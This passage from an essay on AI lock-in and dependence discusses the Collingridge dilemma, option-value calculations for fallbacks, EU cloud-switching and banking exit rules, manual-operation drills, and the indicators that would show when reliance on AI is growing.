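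Somebody would also have to want permanence and get the chance to impose it. MacAskill uses history to argue that people would try. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The motive is certainly common, but people who permanently destroy an alternative may still fail to preserve what they put in its place. The Church's own dominance in western Europe broke down in the Reformation less than two centuries later.

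Karnofsky replies that a society is more likely to end up locked in as time passes, because one that decides against lock-in can reconsider every year, while one that chooses it may never get another chance. If an open society had a 1% chance each year of making an irreversible choice, it would have about a 50% chance of making one within 69 years. The argument works only if some choices are irreversible, which is the point in dispute.

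### Rivals, and rules worth keeping

Competition is the source of change that technology seems least able to remove. Hanson finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, and doubts that one AI would improve so suddenly that its owner could dominate everyone else. Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might still end. The first country to automate science could make centuries' worth of progress within months, the great powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might prove too hard to attack. On Earth, however, attackers eventually found ways past both castles and trenches.

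A central power could also split from within. Even if its army, police and courts all ran copies of one AI, the people commanding them could disagree, and a faction might try to alter the copies it controlled. MacAskill expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent such rebellions unless someone deliberately limits the leaders' power.

Even continued rivalry could lock in an outcome. Karnofsky describes a possible world in which military competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, who do little except strive for resources. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, but anyone who stopped competing would lose to those who continued.

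Some permanent arrangements might be good. Karnofsky mentions protections for human rights, and few people would object to a ban on slavery that no later government could repeal. But it is hard to know which of today's values should be made permanent. The US Constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and Madison owned slaves. It also included an amendment procedure, which Congress and the states used to abolish slavery in 1865. An AI that enforced this procedure would have allowed abolition, but one that enforced the framers' opinions might have prevented it.

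MacAskill accepts that some institutions may have to be permanent to stop a more thorough lock-in of values, and calls this the *lock-in paradox*. Hanson thinks this makes the danger worse, because any authority strong enough to limit competition between values could end up locking in its own.

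## How can a society keep the ability to change course?

Ordinary contracts, laws and training can preserve some ability to change course without creating a new central power. The main difficulty is timing. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

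The imaginary health insurer faced this *Collingridge dilemma*. During its trial, it could have given up AI in an afternoon, but the ten people using it to summarise doctors' letters could not have learned that the model would one day wrongly reject some claims. Eight years later, the insurer can study millions of decisions, but it has only 60 of the 300 assessors it would need to give up AI.

### Making mistakes cheaper to correct

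Collingridge thought society could control technology despite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies. One was to choose technologies with a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them. He also wanted society to keep several technologies in use, and to build many small units instead of a few very large ones. He had studied nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, which were all expensive, took years to build and needed specialised infrastructure.

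If ten regional welfare agencies had separate AI systems, one region could abandon its system while the others carried on. But small units can be less efficient. The ten agencies would probably pay more than one national agency, and they would make some of the same mistakes.

Collingridge also described a *hedging circle*, in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to be safe. Customers then used the extra supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Data centres could increase the use of AI in the same way, since their owners need to keep them busy.

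The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because people can learn from similar decisions before they know anything about a particular technology. In 1999, anyone who had studied large computer systems could have predicted that Horizon would have faults, even though nobody could have listed them. AI models are also unusually easy to replace. Early precautions matter most for the staff, skills and rules that develop around them, because these are much harder to change.

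### What is it worth to be able to turn back?

Economists worked out how to value this ability in the 1970s while studying the development of wild land. Developers who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but they can't restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year showed that a decision-maker who ignores this difference will develop too readily. The extra value of a choice that people can still reverse is called its *option value*, or *quasi-option value*. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and people can learn more before they decide again.

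A two-period example shows how this applies to software. Suppose a system yields a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability p, people discover after the first period that it is harmful. The harm amounts to 200 if they cannot remove the system. If they can, they lose only 20, including the benefit they give up. They can remove it only if they spent 5 at the start on a fallback, such as trained staff who can take over.

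Without the fallback, the expected result is 20 − 200p. With it, the result is 20 − 5 − 20p. The fallback is therefore worth buying when

180 × p > 5, or p > 2.8%

| Probability of harm | Expected result without a fallback | Expected result with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.0 | 14.8 |
| 2.8% | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 5% | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 13.0 |

At a probability of 5%, the fallback is clearly worth buying, yet 19 times out of 20 the system turns out to be safe and the money looks wasted. A manager who has paid for an unused fallback for ten years will find it hard to justify paying for another year. The threshold also depends on how bad the harm could be. If the harm would cost 20,000 instead of 200, the fallback would be worth buying once the probability reached about 1 in 4,000.

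Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Adapted to this example, it is

option value = E[max(keep, remove)] − max(E[keep], E[remove])

E is the average over all possible outcomes. The left-hand term applies to people who learn whether the system is harmful before they choose, and the right-hand term to people who must choose now, knowing only the averages. If p = 5% and removing a safe system would also cost 20, then in the second period keeping a safe system is worth 10, keeping a harmful one is worth −190, and removing either is worth −10. People who can learn first expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, while people who must choose now do best by keeping the system and expect 0. The option is therefore worth 9, which is more than its cost of 5.

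This value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. It comes entirely from being able to act on new information, so Fisher describes it as the value of information to somebody who still has a choice. A fallback and a warning that the system is harmful are therefore each worthless without the other.

### Waiting is usually the expensive way

People could also keep their options open by not adopting the system yet. If they wait one period and learn from somebody else's experience, they lose the first 10 and get the second 10 only if the system is safe. At p = 5% they can expect 9.5, well below the 14 from adopting with a fallback and slightly below the 10 from adopting without one. In this example, waiting beats adoption with a fallback only when the probability of harm is above 50%.

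The benefits lost through delay are a strong argument here against waiting, but not against paying for a fallback. People also learn nothing by waiting if the harm appears only through wide use, as Collingridge feared. Waiting makes more sense when no fallback is possible, for example before a developer publishes a model's weights.

The calculation assumes that the fallback will work, but spare capacity decays when nobody uses it. If neglected staff could take over successfully only one time in four, the threshold would rise from 2.8% to 11%. If regular practice raised the cost from 5 to 7 but made the fallback work nine times in ten, the threshold would be 7 / (180 × 0.9), or 4.3%, so a practiced fallback would be much better value than a neglected one despite its higher cost.

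### When the people who pay are not the people at risk

So far the same people have paid for the fallback and suffered the harm. If the users who pay for it bear only a share s of the harm, they will buy it when

180 × p × s > 5

If they bear a tenth of the harm, the fallback is worth their money only when p is above 28%, although it is worth it to society once p is above 2.8%. If their share of the harm is below 2.8%, they will not buy the fallback even when they are certain that the system is harmful. An insurer whose AI wrongly rejects claims is in roughly this position, because most of the harm falls on patients. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for land, where private owners invest more than is best for society.

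Competition makes this worse, because the fallback costs a quarter of the system's total benefit of 20, and a firm without one can undercut a firm that pays for it. A law requiring every firm in a market to have a fallback removes that disadvantage, but foreign rivals may go ahead without one, and their governments may not require it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or countries could narrow the options, because everyone concentrates on improving the same technology instead of exploring others.

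This is a good reason to prefer cheap precautions. A country that gives up AI for ten years may fall far behind its rivals, but one that spends a little more on training probably won't.

### Which dependence does each measure reduce?

Most existing law is about suppliers, and being able to change supplier easily does nothing for dependence on AI as such.

| Measure | Effect on supplier dependence | Effect on dependence on AI as such | Main cost |
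|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Reduces it, if they fail separately | None, or makes it worse | Testing and maintaining everything twice |
| Portability rules | Reduces it | None, or makes it worse | Work for suppliers, who may raise prices |
| Exit plans | Reduces it, if somebody tests them | Reduces it only if the plan returns work to people | Staff time, and some risk of outages |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Gives time to find a new supplier | Reduces it | Slower work on practice days |
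| Staged deployment | Little | Delays it | Benefits arrive later |
| Expiry dates for permissions | Gives regular chances to leave | Reduces it if people can still do the work | Repeated reviews |
| Access guarantees between governments | Makes a sudden cut-off less likely | None, or makes it worse | Political concessions |

### Several suppliers and the right to leave

The Pentagon's move from Claude to a mixture of models suggests that a large customer can spread its work among suppliers within months. Spreading work this way protects the customer only partly, because models from different companies share some errors and may run in the same data centres. Reliance on a few AI providers could expose financial firms to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to research the European Central Bank (ECB) published in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI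 providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). The ECB had already pushed banks towards using several cloud companies, but its guidance was not binding (*ECB may force banks to rethink cloud just months after Dora*, 2025).

Price is a common reason to choose just one supplier. In 2025 the US government agreed cheap AI deals for its agencies, some at $1 for a year. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares these with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers come with costs. An agency can bargain hardest over the terms of leaving before it signs, when it is least likely to be thinking about them.

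The European Union's Data Act makes some of those terms law for cloud services, which probably include much of the AI that companies rent over the internet. A supplier may require up to two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. If that is technically impossible, the supplier must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once. From 12 January 2027, suppliers must not charge for switching.

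The ban on charges removes only part of the cost of switching. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the remaining costs: paying engineers to test and reconnect applications, paying two suppliers during the change, and rebuilding features if the new supplier has no equivalent. Permanently running two clouds side by side makes a sudden exit easier, but a company that does this may still have to pay a small charge, set at cost, for moving data between them.

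The right to data is also weaker than a right to a working system. The Act does not require suppliers to hand over trade secrets, which probably include a private model like the insurer's. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks that, outside basic infrastructure services, the old supplier does not have to make sure exported data works on the new system. Custom systems are often the hardest to leave, yet the ban on charges does not cover services built mainly for one customer unless the supplier also sells them widely.

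It is too early to judge the Act's effect, and the EU is already revising it. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, about two months after most of the Act began to apply. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that by October 2026 member states had agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, the Digital Omnibus, but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that the proposals add exemptions but do not settle whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or only move their data.

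### Exit plans for banks

European banks have stricter duties under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan for any computer service that supports a critical function. It must identify alternatives and be able to transfer the service to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

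A bank can satisfy the rule's wording on bringing a service in-house by running an AI model on its own computers, and still depend on AI. The rule doesn't require anyone to assess a loan without software. A transition period also doesn't prevent a government from ordering the supplier to stop, because it binds only the supplier.

Large banks already found it hard to reverse their outsourcing. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced by the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78% of all the outsourced critical functions could not easily be moved or brought back. The figures come from the banks' own registers and cover all outsourcing, of which AI was a small part.

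Progress since then is hard to measure. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, writes in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning how to keep their business running. Cloud services rose from about 4% of banks' computing budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's yearly review in November 2026 found cyber and computing weaknesses at 92% of banks. That figure doesn't prove that DORA has failed, because it covers much more than exit plans and supervisors who look harder will find more faults.

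A written exit plan is weak evidence that a bank could leave a supplier. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* cites a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a bank may be free to end a contract and still be stuck in practice. Copla sells help with this problem, but the Post Office's experience over many years supports the warning. Realistic tests are risky, though. Tuominen reports that changes to computer systems caused 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025, and a full rehearsal of leaving a supplier is a very large change. Banks could reduce the risk by moving a small part of the work for a few weeks, which would at least reveal forgotten permissions and connections.

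### Practising without AI

Rehearsing manual operation is the most direct way to reduce dependence on AI, and it has worked fairly well with older technologies. Ukrainian crews restored electricity by hand after the 2015 cyberattack because they still knew how. When criminals attacked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, hospitals went back to paper. They kept emergency care going, but they still had to cancel many appointments, and full recovery took about four months.

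Organisations can also revive skills they have let lapse. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, years after it dropped the subject, because the Navy worried about losing satellite navigation. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found more errors in manual flying. In both cases plenty of people could still teach the skill, an advantage that later users of AI may lack.

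The insurer could practise working without AI quite cheaply. Its original 300 assessors handled 1.2 million claims a year, or 4,000 each, so the 60 it has left could handle 240,000 without AI, a fifth of the total. Suppose each of them works without AI one day in ten. Their wages total €3 million a year, so even if they settled no claims on those days, the practice would cost €300,000 a year, or 25 cents a claim. Going back to 300 assessors would cost another €12 million a year. Practice would not let the insurer run normally without AI, but it would preserve 60 people who can do the job and teach it.

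The evidence on whether experts lose skills is mixed, but experiments have found more consistently that beginners learn less with AI. Newcomers therefore most need practice working without AI, but busy managers will be most tempted to excuse them from it. Drills can also make an organisation look better prepared than it is, because staff who know the AI will be back soon can leave difficult cases until then. A useful drill has to last long enough for those cases to matter, or deliberately include them.

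### Going slowly, and permissions that run out

Staged deployment limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody notices it. CrowdStrike later began releasing its updates in steps for this reason. Staged deployment works best for faults that are common and appear quickly. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 claims has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. With 30,000 claims the chance is about 95%, though somebody still has to recognise the mistake. Slower harms, such as a profession ceasing to train its successors, will not show up in a trial of a few months.

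Introducing a system in stages can lead to avoidable deaths as well as higher costs. If a medical system would save 100 lives a year and half the country waits a year for it, 50 people die who could have lived. The delay is easier to justify when the order is random, because the regions still waiting then provide a fair comparison. Those regions also keep the old way of working in use for a while. Staging gives no further protection once the last region has converted.

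An expiry date would end an AI agent's permission to settle insurance claims by default after, say, two years, unless the insurer or its regulator renewed it. Expiry dates have a poor record in other fields. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an expiry date. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020. The Post Office has also extended its Horizon contract each time it was due to expire, because it had no other system to use.

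An expiry date on an insurer's permission to use AI is of little use unless an alternative exists when that date arrives. A regulator could renew the permission only if the insurer has shown in a recent drill that it can do an agreed share of the work without AI. Managers would then have a reason to protect the fallback every year, even when it looks like a waste. But a regulator that had never refused a renewal might hesitate to refuse one to an insurer with millions of customers, so the required share should be small enough to enforce.

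Early rules can also become locked in. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on a road, and Parliament did not exempt light cars until 1896. The quick revision of the Data Act suggests that modern rules need not last that long, though it may also show that companies can get a rule loosened before anyone knows whether it works. Rules about results are likely to stay useful longer than rules about design. A requirement that hospitals be able to treat emergencies for two weeks without AI would still make sense if the models changed completely, but a requirement to use a particular kind of model might not. Legislators could also give the rules expiry dates.

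### Promises between governments

When an American order cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, foreign users lost access until the United States lifted the controls on 1 July. No exit clause in a commercial contract could have prevented that. In *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey therefore recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments, record the loss of access on its national risk register, and run leading models on computers in the country.

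Such guarantees for AI are too new to have a record. Their weakness is that the government that makes the promise is the one most able to break it, and it is most likely to do so in a crisis. After the 1973 embargo, oil-importing countries backed similar promises with stocks. Members of the International Energy Agency agreed to share oil in a severe shortage, and net importers among them must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of imports. A copy of a model on British computers would serve a similar purpose, and it would keep working after a dispute began. But the developer would have to trust Britain with the model's weights, and every additional copy gives thieves another target.

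Choosing a fallback from a different country may not help either. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open-weight models. If it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both Britain's main supply and its reserve. They also warn the United States that unexplained restrictions on AI could lead allies to build their own, just as Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system partly because it feared that the Americans might deny it GPS. This duplication would be wasteful, but it would leave the world with more independent systems.

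Even a perfect guarantee would ensure only that Britain kept its access to advanced AI. It would not help if a fault affected all advanced AI and Britain needed to turn it off.

### How would anyone notice that dependence was growing?

People can escape Collingridge's dilemma only if they notice dependence while it is still easy to reduce. Adoption rates are a poor measure of dependence. Better indicators exist, but the ones that organisations publish regularly are mostly about suppliers.

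| Indicator | Kind of dependence | Who measures it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical outsourced functions that are hard to move to another supplier | Supplier | The ECB, yearly, for large banks and all outsourcing (82%) |
| Share of banks' outsourcing budget that goes to the 30 largest external suppliers | Supplier | The ECB, yearly (half) |
| Time needed to replace an AI model | Supplier | Organisations that have had to do it, such as the Pentagon |
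| Share of normal work that staff complete in a drill without AI | AI as such | No regular public figures |
| How long an essential service can run without AI | AI as such | No regular public figures |
| Newcomers who can do the job unaided, for each expert who retires | AI as such | No regular public figures |
| Share of planted errors that staff catch in the AI's work | AI as such | Researchers, in small experiments |

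The two missing figures from drills would be the most useful, and regulators could collect them with powers they already have over banks, hospitals and electricity companies. They would have to check the results, because a company that would lose its permission after a bad drill has a reason to arrange an easy one. They should also be careful about publishing details that an attacker could use to choose targets.

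How serious a poor drill result is depends on how long people can go without the service. Patients can wait a few weeks for an insurer to pay a bill, so an insurer that manages only a fifth of its normal work may still get through a month without AI by settling urgent claims first. It is much more serious if an electricity company needs a week to restart by hand, because hospitals and water pumps may run out of backup power within days.

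The trend matters as well. Suppose three years ago the insurer's staff could do 40% of its work without AI, and now they can do 20%. Rebuilding a full staff would take about a year longer than it would have then, and some of the people who would have to train new hires are close to retirement.
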